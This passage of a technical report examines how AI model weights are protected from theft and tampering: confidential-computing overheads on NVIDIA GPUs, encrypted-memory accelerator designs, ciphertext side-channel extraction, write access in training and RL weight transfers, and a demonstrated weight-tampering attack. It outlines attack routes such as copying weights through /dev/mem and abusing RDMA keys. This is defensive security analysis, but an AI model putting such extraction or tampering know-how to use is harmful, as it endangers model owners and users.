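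Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts weights in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that it does, but their list of what Blackwell encrypts includes PCIe copies, commands and NVLink traffic, not HBM. They also measured only performance, not security. In its own account of confidential computing on Blackwell, NVIDIA advertises NVLink encryption but doesn't mention encrypted HBM, which would be an odd omission if the chip had it. The most likely explanation is that Asad and Grunseid were describing the whole protected system loosely, and that Blackwell's HBM also holds plaintext.

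This evidence does not cover Rubin. It is safer to assume that a chip's HBM is unencrypted until NVIDIA documents that it is encrypted.

The distinction matters for physical probing but not for a malicious hypervisor, which the firewall blocks either way. According to Gu and colleagues, the confidential computing threat model excludes probing of HBM because opening the package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

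### What it costs

NVIDIA advertises confidential inference at up to 98% of normal speed. Its own results, for a 397-billion-weight Qwen model on B300 GPUs, show throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran a wider range of tests on a server with eight B200s, comparing the same set-up with confidential mode on and off. Most of these tests used SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models.

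| Model and software | GPUs | Workload | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 B200 | 16–64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, standard SGLang | 1 B200 | 16–64 requests | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1 B200 | 1–32 requests, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), patched SGLang | 8 B200s | 32 requests, 1,024 in and 2,048 out | About 3% |
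| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), patched SGLang | 8 B200s | 32 requests, 1,024 in and 256 out | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, SGLang with NVIDIA's changes | B300s | 4–256 requests, 1,024 in and 1,024 out | 2.0–7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, SGLang with NVIDIA's changes | B300s | 4–256 requests, 8,192 in and 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% |

The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed. Communication causes the slowdown, and small transfers are slowed most because every transfer has a fixed overhead, including 3 to 6 microseconds to set up the cipher. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, a 4 KB transfer takes about 30 microseconds and a 64 MB transfer about 7 milliseconds, so the larger one carries 16,000 times as much data in about 220 times as long.

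Confidential mode also adds a fixed delay to each command. Launching a GPU program took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally, and a language model launches many of these programs for every token. When Asad and Grunseid ran a 9-billion-weight Qwen model with the vLLM serving program, each step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, which cut throughput by a third. The extra time per step matches the added delay of about 185 launches.

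One remedy is to record a sequence of launches as a CUDA graph, which the host can then start with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Processing more requests together also helps, because they share the overhead of each launch.

The large loss for Qwen3-8B had another cause. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the host while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy delayed the next step and left the GPU idle. The patched version moves the copying to a separate thread, which almost eliminates the loss. Nemotron's design already prevents this overlap, so the problem slowed it very little. An operator who tries confidential mode with unpatched software could easily conclude that the hardware is much slower than it is.

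Loading the weights uses large transfers, but there is so much data that the delay is noticeable. With confidential computing on, Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s into the GPU in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, compared with 51.6 GB/s normally. Our 140 GB model would therefore take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of about 3. The encryption for each GPU runs on a single processor core, so adding cores doesn't speed it up. The delay occurs only once per start-up if the weights then stay in HBM. A service that keeps swapping models, or stores part of a model in host memory, would have the delay repeatedly.

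With several GPUs, most of the remaining performance loss comes from encrypting the traffic between them. For MiniMax-M2.7, that traffic slows the service most while the model reads the prompt, so the loss is smaller for long answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the throughput. Training involves much more communication, and each step took 13% longer for a 41-billion-weight model in 16-bit arithmetic.

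### Can the accelerator protect itself without the host's processor?

NVIDIA's design relies on the confidential VM as well as the GPU. The VM handles the weights in plaintext before the GPU receives them, and it can decrypt anything the copy engines send out, so an attacker who breaks into the VM can obtain the weights without defeating the GPU's firewall. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs.

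Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, describe an alternative that trusts only the accelerator. They built it by modifying the firmware and software of Huawei's Ascend 910A, an NPU with 32 GB of HBM. The model's owner agrees on a key directly with the NPU and encrypts both the weights and the compiled programs for the model's operations. Loading and running the model then works as follows:

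1. The host copies the encrypted model and the user's encrypted input into the NPU's HBM. It can read this memory but cannot decrypt the contents.
2. The host tells the NPU to run the model. The NPU then removes the host's access to the memory holding the model, the input and the working data, using an IOMMU on the NPU itself.
3. The NPU confirms that the host's access is gone, then decrypts the weights in place. If the removal fails, it stops.
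4. After running the model, the NPU encrypts the output with the user's key. Only then does it give the host access to the memory holding that output.

The weights stay decrypted and locked between requests, so the NPU doesn't have to repeat that work each time. They are in plaintext in HBM, as on Hopper.

Even without access to memory, a malicious host could steal the weights, because it still gives the NPU its list of tasks and could add one that copies weights into the output. To prevent this, the model's owner computes an authentication code for the correct sequence of programs. The user authenticates both that code and the programs' memory addresses. Before decrypting the weights, the NPU checks both against the tasks it has received, and it does not run if anything has changed.

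Dhar and colleagues found that their protections generally slowed Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights by less than 0.1%. For GPT-Neo, with 125 million weights, the slowdown was 16% on a 50-token input but 0.91% on a 2,000-token input. As with NVIDIA's design, the fixed overhead matters most when there is little computation.

These tests used one request at a time, and Dhar and colleagues excluded side channels and designed the system for a single tenant. The host also cannot do routine work on the text, such as converting a prompt into tokens, so the researchers suggest doing that in a browser extension on the user's computer. A commercial service would have to move every such task off the host.

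The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires any accelerator that handles the most sensitive weights to revoke the host's memory access before decrypting incoming data, and to finish encrypting any output before restoring that access. The accelerator must control this isolation itself, so that even a fully privileged host cannot override it. The draft also calls for buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, including checking that the host cannot access their memory.

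NVIDIA's design seems to satisfy the rule about the order of events, since the weights are decrypted only inside a region the host cannot access. But Thiergart and colleagues judge that Blackwell falls short of the requirement for control, because its memory isolation depends on the processor's trusted environment. They advise AI companies to raise such requirements with chipmakers while new accelerators are still being designed, since hardware security features take years to develop.

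Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are moving towards closer integration between the processor and the GPU. Under a scheme called Trusted I/O, a VM that has verified a GPU can let it read the VM's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. This would remove the staging buffer and much of its overhead, but the VM would have to trust the GPU with its memory. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell still supported only the staging buffer as of NVIDIA driver version 590.

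## Can weights stay encrypted until they are on the chip?

Weights can stay encrypted until they are on the chip if the accelerator has an encryption engine between the memory chips and its cores. The memory holds only ciphertext, and the engine decrypts each piece of the weights as it arrives. This would protect weights in HBM, where current GPUs very probably store them in plaintext. However, researchers have tested such designs mainly in simulation, with memory far slower than HBM.

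### How the encryption works

The usual cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. If the engine applied AES directly to the weights, it could start decrypting only after the data arrived. Designers therefore prefer counter mode, in which the engine encrypts a counter instead of the data. The counter usually consists of the data's address and a version number that increases with every write. AES turns the counter into a pad, a string of random-looking bits. The engine then combines the pad with the data using XOR, which flips each data bit wherever the pad has a 1:

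$$\text{ciphertext} = \text{data} \oplus \text{AES}_{\text{key}}(\text{address} \,\|\, \text{version})$$

The two bars mean the address and version are joined end to end. XORing the ciphertext with the same pad gives the data back. The engine has the address before the data arrives from DRAM, so it can compute the pad during the wait.

The engine must never use the same pad for two different pieces of data. If it did, an attacker could XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel the pad and get the XOR of the two originals. If one original were all zeros, the result would be the other original.

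*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an encryption engine could expose a model if it saved work by using one 16-byte pad for all four parts of a 64-byte block. An attacker finds the most common ciphertext value in the block and guesses that it stands for zero, which is common in neural networks. If the guess is right, that ciphertext is the pad, and the attacker can decrypt the rest of the block.

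### Detecting altered and outdated data

Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. In counter mode, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. The chip therefore uses a second secret key to compute an authentication code from each block's ciphertext, address and version number, and stores the code with the block. When it reads the block, it recomputes the code and reports an error if the result differs from the stored code. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid code for altered data or move a valid block to another address undetected.

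An attacker could still record a block along with its code and version number, wait for the chip to write newer data, and put all three back. They match one another, so the check passes. To guarantee that the data is current, the chip needs a reliable record of each block's latest version.

General-purpose processors have too little on-chip memory to hold this record, so they keep the version numbers in DRAM and protect them with a hash tree. Each node of the tree authenticates several nodes below it, and the root stays on the chip. If an attacker restores an old version number, it won't match the nodes above it.

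*MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Intel's SGX, an early TEE for main processors. SGX stored a 56-bit version number for every 64-byte block, which added 11% to storage and memory traffic. Our 140 GB model has about 2.2 billion such blocks, so it would need 15 GB of version numbers and 17.5 GB of 8-byte authentication codes. A tree with eight branches per node would have 11 levels.

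Lee, Kim and colleagues write in *TNPU* that this overhead led Intel to limit SGX's protected region to 128 MB. A later version for servers encrypts much more memory but has no hardware integrity protection.

### Why training is harder than inference

During inference, the weights don't change after loading, so one version number can cover them all. Hua and colleagues' design, MGX, keeps this number in a register on the chip and increases it when a new model is loaded. Sharing the number is safe because each block's address still gives it a different pad. An attacker cannot change the register, so the chip doesn't need a hash tree. If the attacker restores a block from an earlier model, the block's code fails the check because the chip computed that code with an older version number.

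The intermediate results do change, but in a predictable order. MGX gives them version numbers based on the input and the layer that produced them. With 64-bit numbers and fewer than 256 layers, the chip could process 2^56 inputs before needing a new key.

Training rewrites the weights at every step, so the chip has to encrypt them again and compute new codes. It also has to reject weights that were valid one step earlier. MGX can still use one version number for all the weights and increase it with each update, because the training method Hua and colleagues consider writes every weight the same number of times.

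This fails if a program updates only some layers, because the skipped layers would still be encrypted under the old version number. The chip would need a separate number for each group of weights that it updates together. If training restarts from a checkpoint and the version number also returns to its earlier value, the chip must change its key to avoid reusing pads. The optimizer values, which make up half of the 1,120 GB in our training example, also need protection, but Hua and colleagues' example uses a simple update rule without them.

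### The cost at HBM speed

A fast AES engine handles 16 bytes per clock cycle, or 32 GB/s at 2 GHz. An accelerator with 8 TB/s of HBM bandwidth would need 250 of them, and Rubin, with 19.2 TB/s, would need 600.

*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) lists an engine of this kind with 78,800 logic gates that uses 165 picojoules per 16-byte block. On these figures, 250 engines would need about 20 million gates and 83 watts. The lower energy estimate in *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) would reduce the power to 32 watts. Naskar's figure for gate size in an older, 28-nanometre manufacturing process gives a total area of about 8 square millimetres.

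A large datacentre chip has room for the encryption hardware. Its power use is more of a concern, but these accelerators already draw around a kilowatt. The estimates cover only encryption, and computing the authentication codes would require additional hardware.

The codes also take up memory bandwidth:

| Authentication codes | Extra traffic | Codes for a 140 GB model | Time for Rubin to read the model |
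|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 GB | 7.3 ms |
| 8 bytes per 64-byte block | 12.5% | 17.5 GB | 8.2 ms |
| 8 bytes per 512-byte block | 1.6% | 2.2 GB | 7.4 ms |

Larger blocks need fewer codes, but the chip must read a whole block to check any part of it. This wastes little bandwidth for a language model's weights, because the chip usually reads them in long continuous stretches.

### Reducing the cost of the checks

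MGX and TNPU, both published in 2022, were designed to eliminate the hash tree. Hua and colleagues simulated MGX on an open-source accelerator design from Xilinx and found an overhead of less than 1%, compared with 20–30% for general-purpose protection.

TNPU uses a TEE on the main processor to store a version number for each tensor (an array of weights or results). In Lee and colleagues' simulations, two NPU designs ran 10.0% and 7.5% faster this way than with a tree. When three NPUs shared the same security caches, the gains rose to 13.3% and 8.7%. Unlike MGX, TNPU requires the owner to trust the main processor.

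SeDA reduces the overhead of the authentication codes by XORing all the codes in a layer into a single layer code, which is small enough to keep on the chip. XOR gives the same result in any order, so an attacker could otherwise swap two blocks without changing the layer code. SeDA prevents this by including each block's position in its code.

The chip can't check a layer's code until it has read the whole layer. SeDA also allows a single code for the entire model, but then the check finishes only at the end of inference. The chip would have to withhold its output until then, or it might release an answer computed from altered weights.

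Xuan and colleagues simulated SeDA on a server chip modelled on Google's first TPU and an edge chip modelled on Samsung's Exynos 990 phone processor. They ran 13 models, including image classifiers, a speech recogniser and a transformer.

| Protection scheme | Slowdown on server chip | Slowdown on edge chip |
|---|---|---|
| SGX-style, 64-byte blocks | 22.0% | 21.1% |
| SGX-style, 512-byte blocks | 8.5% | 5.8% |
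| MGX-style, 64-byte blocks | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| MGX-style, 512-byte blocks | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| SeDA | Under 1% | Almost none |

MGX performed much worse in this comparison than in Hua and colleagues' own tests, probably because of the block sizes. Hua and colleagues matched each block to the amount of data the accelerator moves at once, whereas this comparison used fixed blocks of 64 or 512 bytes. SeDA's advantage over MGX with matched blocks is therefore likely to be smaller than the table shows.

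SeDA also uses fewer AES engines, but this may weaken the encryption. It generates one pad per block, then makes a pad for each 16-byte part by XORing the block's pad with a different round key, which AES derives from the main key. Xuan and colleagues extend this to combinations of round keys in the 2026 paper and argue that each resulting pad looks random. But the difference between two pads in the same block depends only on the round keys. If the chip uses the same combinations throughout memory, an attacker could learn these differences from a single block known to contain zeros. The attacker could then decrypt all of any other block in which they knew one part. Separate engines avoid this problem, and the estimates above suggest that a datacentre chip could accommodate them.

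The 2026 paper reports the same slowdowns on the same simulated chips and adds figures for energy. With 64-byte blocks on the server chip, SGX-style protection increased the energy used for memory access by 30.8% and MGX-style protection by 13.8%. The new design added less than 1.6%.

It also has a method for choosing block sizes when successive layers divide the data differently. Suppose one layer writes pieces of 12 values and the next reads pieces of 8, with 4 values overlapping. The overlap leaves remainders of 8 and 4 values. The method takes the greatest common divisor of the overlap and the two remainders, which gives blocks of 4 values. Both layers can then read and check whole blocks without fetching extra data.

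The simulated server chip had 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth, about a thousandth of Rubin's. The extra traffic from the codes should remain about the same share of total traffic at higher speeds, but these simulations don't show whether hundreds of encryption engines could keep up with HBM.

### Tessera and chips with shared memory

Naskar demonstrated the risk to weights in shared DRAM on a small board, NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier, using three small models (ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DistilBERT-Tiny). A standard driver interface gave the physical addresses of the weights. An attacking program with root privileges then mapped those addresses through `/dev/mem`, a Linux interface to physical memory, and copied every byte of the weights without needing to exploit a software flaw.

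Naskar's proposed design, Tessera, would leave only encrypted weights in the shared DRAM:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random AES key, then encrypts that key for a specific device and application.
2. When the application loads the model, a secure processor on the chip checks the application's identity. It decrypts the key and sends it directly to the decryption engine, so the key never enters DRAM.
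3. The NPU requests 64 bytes of weights. The engine calculates the pad from their address while the DRAM fetches them.
4. The engine XORs the pad with the ciphertext and puts the decrypted weights in the NPU's SRAM, which the main processor cannot access.
5. If the operating system switches to another task, the hardware erases the SRAM and the engine's key first.

Access to the SRAM depends on an IOMMU that trusted firmware sets up, so a flaw in either could still expose the decrypted weights. Naskar calculates that erasing the SRAM and saving the NPU's state would take 5 to 10 microseconds, not counting the time needed to fetch the interrupted task's weights again.

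Nobody has built a Tessera chip, so Naskar estimated its speed from measurements on three existing machines. Computing a pad in software took 4.2 to 16.8 nanoseconds, and fetching data from DRAM took 38.7 to 71.6, so the pad would be ready before the data on all three machines. The remaining delay is about two clock cycles in every 128, which gives a projected 22.1 GB/s, or 98.4% of peak memory speed. An engine that waited for the data before starting AES would reach 72% of peak on the Xavier.

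The projection is an upper limit because it leaves out details of DRAM scheduling and competition for memory. It is also based on much slower memory than a datacentre accelerator has, slow enough that a single AES engine at 1.4 GHz could keep up with it.

Naskar also claims that existing AMD and Intel memory encryption can increase traffic up to 32-fold, because the chip must fetch a 4 KB page to decrypt 128 bytes. But *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) says these processors encrypt each memory block independently so that programs can access any block efficiently. If that's right, the chip doesn't need to fetch the whole page, and the 32-fold increase doesn't occur.

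Tessera's encryption also needs more work. Naskar's formula gives one counter per 64-byte line, but AES produces only 16 bytes of pad from each counter. A real chip would need a different counter for each 16-byte part, or it would be open to the shared-pad attack that SeDA describes. The counters have no version number, so a developer who updated the weights would have to change the key or another part of the counter.

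Tessera's most serious gap is its lack of authentication codes. Anyone who can write to the DRAM could flip chosen bits in the weights undetected. Naskar considers this the top priority for future work and suggests adding codes and a hash tree. The reasoning behind MGX implies that the tree is unnecessary for unchanging weights, because an attacker has no older version to restore. Codes tied to each block's address and the particular model should be enough.

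### When the ciphertext gives the weights away

Many main processors encrypt memory without counters, because counters for a large memory take up space and time. AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX, for example, use deterministic encryption, according to Yuan and colleagues. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and its address, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. A malicious host that can read the ciphertext can therefore tell whether a value has changed, even though it cannot decrypt it.

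This is enough to reveal some cryptographic keys. If a program copies a key's bits one after another to the same address, the pattern of repeated ciphertexts shows which neighbouring bits are equal. *CipherH* (Deng, Li and colleagues) presents a tool for finding such leaks in cryptographic software.

A model's weights don't leak in this way, because the program loads them before inference and doesn't rewrite them. But it repeatedly writes intermediate results to the same addresses, and those results depend on the weights. Exact repeats would be rare among ordinary decimal numbers, but neural networks make them much more common because many use ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero.

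HyperTheft uses these repeats to create a working substitute for the model. The attacker needs to know what type of input the model takes, such as natural images, and whether it predicts categories or numbers. They don't need the model's architecture or its training data. The attack on an image classifier works like this:

1. The attacker collects images of the same general type and trains small models to tell pairs of categories apart. Yuan and colleagues used 28 pairs.
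2. The attacker runs these models and records when consecutive writes to the same address are identical.
3. The attacker trains another network to turn each recording into weights for a substitute model that can do the same task. This took about seven and a half hours on one older GPU.
4. The attacker records the victim model as it runs and gives the recording to this network, which generates the substitute's weights.

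One recording is enough for a model with two categories. For more categories, the attacker needs at least one recording per category and generates a separate substitute for each.

The substitutes behave like the original model but do not contain its weights. On a two-category image task, substitutes for a ResNet model were right 78–82% of the time, compared with 90–95% for the original. With ten categories, accuracy was 68–73%, but it rose to 91–94% when the attacker generated 21 substitutes for each category and took a majority vote. The extra substitutes did not require more recordings.

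The generated weights also make other attacks easier. An attacker who can query the victim could use its answers to train a substitute further. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a substitute that started from the generated weights matched the victim with queries equal to about 15% of the victim's training data, compared with at least 80% for one trained from scratch.

Most of these recordings came from a simulation, because the tool for precise recording did not work with the latest AMD firmware. For Vision Transformers, the largest models tested, Yuan and colleagues used a coarser tool and reconstructed only the attention layers, which they assumed were the only part inside the TEE.

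The attack would be difficult to extend to a large language model. Such a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, and HyperTheft would need a recording and a substitute for every choice. The attack also doesn't apply directly to a model whose intermediate results stay in the memory of a GPU in confidential mode, because the host cannot read that memory even in encrypted form.

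Processor makers can reduce the leak by preventing the host from reading the ciphertext. Intel's TDX returns zeros when outside software reads a protected VM's memory, although other devices or physical probes may still obtain the ciphertext. Researchers have also proposed randomising some of the data that AMD's processors encrypt, but Yuan and colleagues report that this slows programs considerably and that vendors have not adopted it.

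Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to intermediate results before writing them to memory, so that equal values differ slightly. They expect neural networks to tolerate this, especially with suitable training, but they did not test it.

Counter mode with changing version numbers prevents repeated ciphertexts. MGX gives every write to an address a new version number, so equal results produce different ciphertexts. TNPU would still reveal repeated results, because it encrypts most of the NPU's data without counters and uses its version numbers only to check integrity.

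## Who needs to write to the weights in training and in inference?

During training, the weights need to change only when the optimizer updates them at the end of each step and when a checkpoint is loaded, either at the start or after a crash. During inference, nothing needs to change them once the model has loaded. Under the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its job requires, very few components could write to the weights. Most real systems grant write access much more broadly.

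### One training step

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the accelerators run the model on a batch of text. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to calculate the gradients. The accelerators average their gradients, and the optimizer uses the averages to update the weights. The program periodically saves a checkpoint.

| Operation | Access to weights | Access to other data |
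|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Read | Writes intermediate results |
| Backward pass | Read | Reads intermediate results, writes gradients |
| Gradient exchange | None | Reads and writes gradients |
| Optimizer update | Read and write | Reads gradients, updates optimizer values |
| Saving a checkpoint | Read | Reads optimizer values, writes files |
| Loading a checkpoint | Write | Reads files, writes optimizer values |

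In large runs where each accelerator holds only a share of the working weights, its memory must also accept weights written over the network. The accelerator has to fetch the rest of a layer from the others before using that layer, so temporary copies arrive throughout the step.

An attacker who tampers with the working weights during training distorts the gradients for only one step, because the optimizer overwrites the working weights at every step with new ones made from the master copy. A change to the master copy lasts, and the program saves it in every later checkpoint.

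An attacker can also change the weights without writing to them. Adam, a widely used optimizer, updates each weight $w$ roughly like this:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ and $v$ are the optimizer's running averages of the gradient and its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $\eta$ is 0.00001 and both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are 0.0001, the weight moves by 0.00001. If an attacker overwrites $m$ with 1, the weight moves by about 0.1, which is larger in magnitude than most weights in a language model. Write protection during training therefore has to cover the gradients and optimizer values too.

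Page tables are poorly suited to this because one program usually runs every operation listed in the table with the same mappings. A developer could move the optimizer into a separate program and leave the main one with read-only access to the weights. But the main program would still produce the gradients, so an attacker who controlled it could steer the updates.

### Why inference servers leave weights writable

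Write protection is more useful in inference, when the weights stay fixed, but serving programs rarely store the weights separately from intermediate results, which change. CUDA's ordinary allocation call returns memory that the whole program can read and write. PyTorch, the library most of these programs are built on, takes large blocks of this memory and divides them between weights and intermediate results. The hardware sets permissions for whole pages, and one page can hold both, so making the weights on that page read-only would also block writes to the intermediate results.

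*WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same weights can be stored differently in training and inference. When loading a model, the inference program may split the weights differently among accelerators, reorder them, pack several together, or quantize them (store each one in fewer bits). It needs write access while it does this, but could give up that access afterwards.

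Adapters are another reason to keep write access. A LoRA adapter customises a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains 67 million weights. With a typical inner dimension of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 262,000 weights, or 0.4% as many. A server can keep the adapter separate and add its effect on every pass, which leaves $W$ unchanged. Merging the adapter into $W$ avoids that arithmetic, but the server has to rewrite $W$ whenever the operator changes adapters.

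### Reinforcement learning replaces the weights repeatedly

In reinforcement learning, inference servers generate answers and a trainer uses the scores of those answers to update the model. The servers then need the new weights for the next batch, so their memory has to accept updates throughout the run. Slow updates waste GPU time. In one production workload, Jiang and colleagues observed GPUs stalled on weight transfer for up to 27% of the running time.

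Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *fabric-lib*, describe a much faster system built at the AI search company Perplexity. It sends new weights for Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion of them, from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.2 seconds:

1. At start-up, a controller collects the name, shape and location of every weight. It works out which training GPU will send each piece to which inference GPU, and gives the schedule to all the training GPUs.
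2. After each training step, the controller signals the training GPUs to begin.
3. The training GPUs reassemble each matrix from its pieces and convert it from 16 bits per weight to 8.
4. Network cards write the result directly into the inference GPUs' memory.

Preparation takes most of the time. On one GPU, reassembling the matrices took 518 milliseconds and waiting for other GPUs took 357. Network transfers that didn't overlap with other work took at most 42 milliseconds.

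The last step uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which extends DMA across a network. The sender needs the address of the destination and a remote key, a number that the receiving network card checks. Software on the inference server takes no part in the transfer and, as Licker and colleagues note, is not notified of it, so it cannot inspect the new weights before they replace the old ones. An attacker who took over a training machine could use its keys to alter the model on the inference servers. RDMA has separate permissions for remote reads and writes, so the servers could at least refuse remote reads, and a stolen key would then let an attacker alter the weights but not copy them.

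Sending the weights through a buffer gives the server more control over how they are written into place. Jiang and colleagues found that a trillion-weight model took up more than 60 GB on each 80 GB GPU and left less than 5 GB for buffers, so their system transfers the weights in chunks. A program on the inference GPU rearranges each chunk and writes it into place, so the network needs write access only to the buffer. The program could also check an authentication code for each chunk before installing it. To check the whole model before installing any of it, the server would need space for a second copy, probably in host memory.

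*FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that also limits message size, in this case to 1 GiB. The system sends 260 GB of weights to six inference engines after every step, which takes 15 to 18 seconds and pauses text generation. Moving the data would take only about 0.7 seconds per receiving machine. The system spends the rest of the time gathering, converting and loading the weights.

A server can avoid remote writes by fetching the weights itself. In *RLBoost* (2025), each training node copies the full model into host memory, and inference servers pull it from there when they are ready. This reduces the risk of sabotage but increases the risk of theft, because every training node holds a complete copy that any registered server can pull. By contrast, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sending weights from GPU to GPU without passing them through host memory or storage.

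Weight updates would be easier to sign and check if they were saved as files, but files are slow. *Laminar* (2025) reports that preparing one 4 GB piece of a 32-billion-weight model for storage took about 8 seconds, and sending it over an ordinary network took another 10 to 20. Developers who want fast updates therefore have a strong reason to skip the file step, where signatures would normally be checked.

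The SL5 draft would restrict where these updates can go. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each enclave that holds sensitive weights to one building and require encrypted physical media for transfers above the enclave's outbound limit. They speculate that reinforcement learning across several sites could use such media to synchronise once a day. A system that updates its servers after every step would need its trainer and servers in the same enclave.

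### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker could change a model's answers by altering its weights in a running machine. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes the demonstration, which used NVIDIA hardware, as a collaboration with NVIDIA.

According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, researchers made a model give a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on the compromised hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign of it.

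The attacker needs network access to either the data processing unit (DPU), a chip that helps run a datacentre's infrastructure, or the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer for managing a server remotely. From the DPU, the attacker can read and modify code and data in the machine's memory, so a thief could also use this route to steal the weights. The attack works only if the operator has disabled certain security settings.

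NVIDIA responded that the scenarios were not new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings, considered them credible and essentially the same as other DMA attacks. An IOMMU that confined the DPU to its own buffers should therefore stop its DMA from reaching weights in host memory. Eclypsium sells a platform that monitors AI datacentre hardware, so it has a commercial interest in publicising this danger. The demonstration is good evidence that altered weights can produce targeted false answers, but it doesn't show how many datacentres have the vulnerable settings.

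### Preventing and detecting changes

The available defences stop different writers:

| Method | What it stops or detects | What it misses | Cost of an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mapping | Stray writes by the serving program | The driver, other devices and bit flips | Restore write access, then remove it |
| Signed checkpoint, hashed at load | Changes to the files after signing | Changes after loading | Sign the new version |
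| Repeated hashing in memory | Any change still present at the next check | Brief changes, or a compromised checker | Compute new reference hashes |
| Signed accelerator code | Writes by unauthorised GPU programs | Flaws in authorised programs, writes by other devices | None for weights, but new code needs approval |
| Weights in read-only memory | Writes to the base weights after manufacture | Changes to adapters | Make new chips |

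Setting the read-only bit has almost no downside in a service that rarely changes models, but it would not have stopped Eclypsium's attack, because a DPU's writes do not go through the serving program's page table.

A signed checkpoint comes with a list of hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. NVIDIA signs models in its NGC catalogue this way, using the SHA-256 hash function. The loader recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. One processor core can hash roughly 2 GB per second, so a 140 GB model would take about 70 seconds on one core or a little over 2 seconds on 32. The loader should hash the same bytes it sends to the accelerator. If it checks the file and then reads it again, an attacker could change the copy in the page cache between the two reads. A valid signature also doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the model before the developer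 signed it.

Hashes from the checkpoint usually won't match the weights in GPU memory, because the serving program has split, packed or quantized them. The owner could instead compute reference hashes immediately after a verified load and check the memory against them from time to time. Suppose a checker hashes a random 1% of the model's 67,000 pages every minute, which means reading only 1.4 GB. If an attacker has altered one page, the chance of catching the change within an hour is

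$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%$$

With ten altered pages, the chance of detection rises to 99.8%. These odds assume that the attacker leaves the change in place and cannot tamper with the checker. Eclypsium's attacker could modify code as well as data, so the checker and its reference hashes would need to be outside the memory the attacker can reach.

An encrypted memory system with integrity codes checks every read, so it catches tampering sooner. But it accepts writes from the accelerator's own cores, because the chip creates a valid code for each one. The SL5 draft addresses that gap by allowing only signed programs to run on accelerators that hold sensitive weights. Researchers would have to get each new GPU program tested and signed before using it there.

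### Weights fixed in the circuit

The Canadian company Taalas makes a chip, HC1, whose weights nobody can rewrite. It stores them in mask ROM, memory whose contents depend on the pattern of metal laid down in the factory. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, co-founder Ljubisa Bajic says the first version, which runs the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, generates 17,000 tokens per second for each user. The company chose this design for speed and cost, so the protection against tampering is a side benefit.

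The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that a single transistor stores four bits and does the related multiplication. Each chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that current equipment can print, and holds about 8 billion weights. A 70-billion-weight model would need nine of these chips, or four of the next generation, which Taalas plans to hold 20 billion weights each. To fit the first model, Taalas reduced the weights to a mix of 3 and 6 bits, which Bajic acknowledges made the model's answers somewhat worse.

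A new model requires changes to two metal layers, and The Next Platform reports that it takes two months to go from receiving the weights to having working cards. The owner then has to replace the old cards. This delay is a safety problem if a model turns out to have a dangerous flaw. It also rules out using the design for reinforcement learning, at least for the base weights.

The chip still has writable SRAM for intermediate results and LoRA adapters. The newsletter *AI baked into silicon* points out that someone who hacked this memory might be able to remove the model's guardrails. An adapter has far fewer numbers than the base model, so the owner has less to check, but the adapter needs the same signing and write protection as ordinary weights.

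Academic designs make a similar division. *ROMA* (2025) puts the base model in ROM and keeps adapters and intermediate results in SRAM. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores two weights per transistor by limiting each weight to three possible values, and also uses adapters for customisation. *CHIPSMORE* (2026) keeps the base weights in resistive memory, which retains its contents without power. This memory can be programmed electrically, so its protection would depend on who controls the programming circuit.

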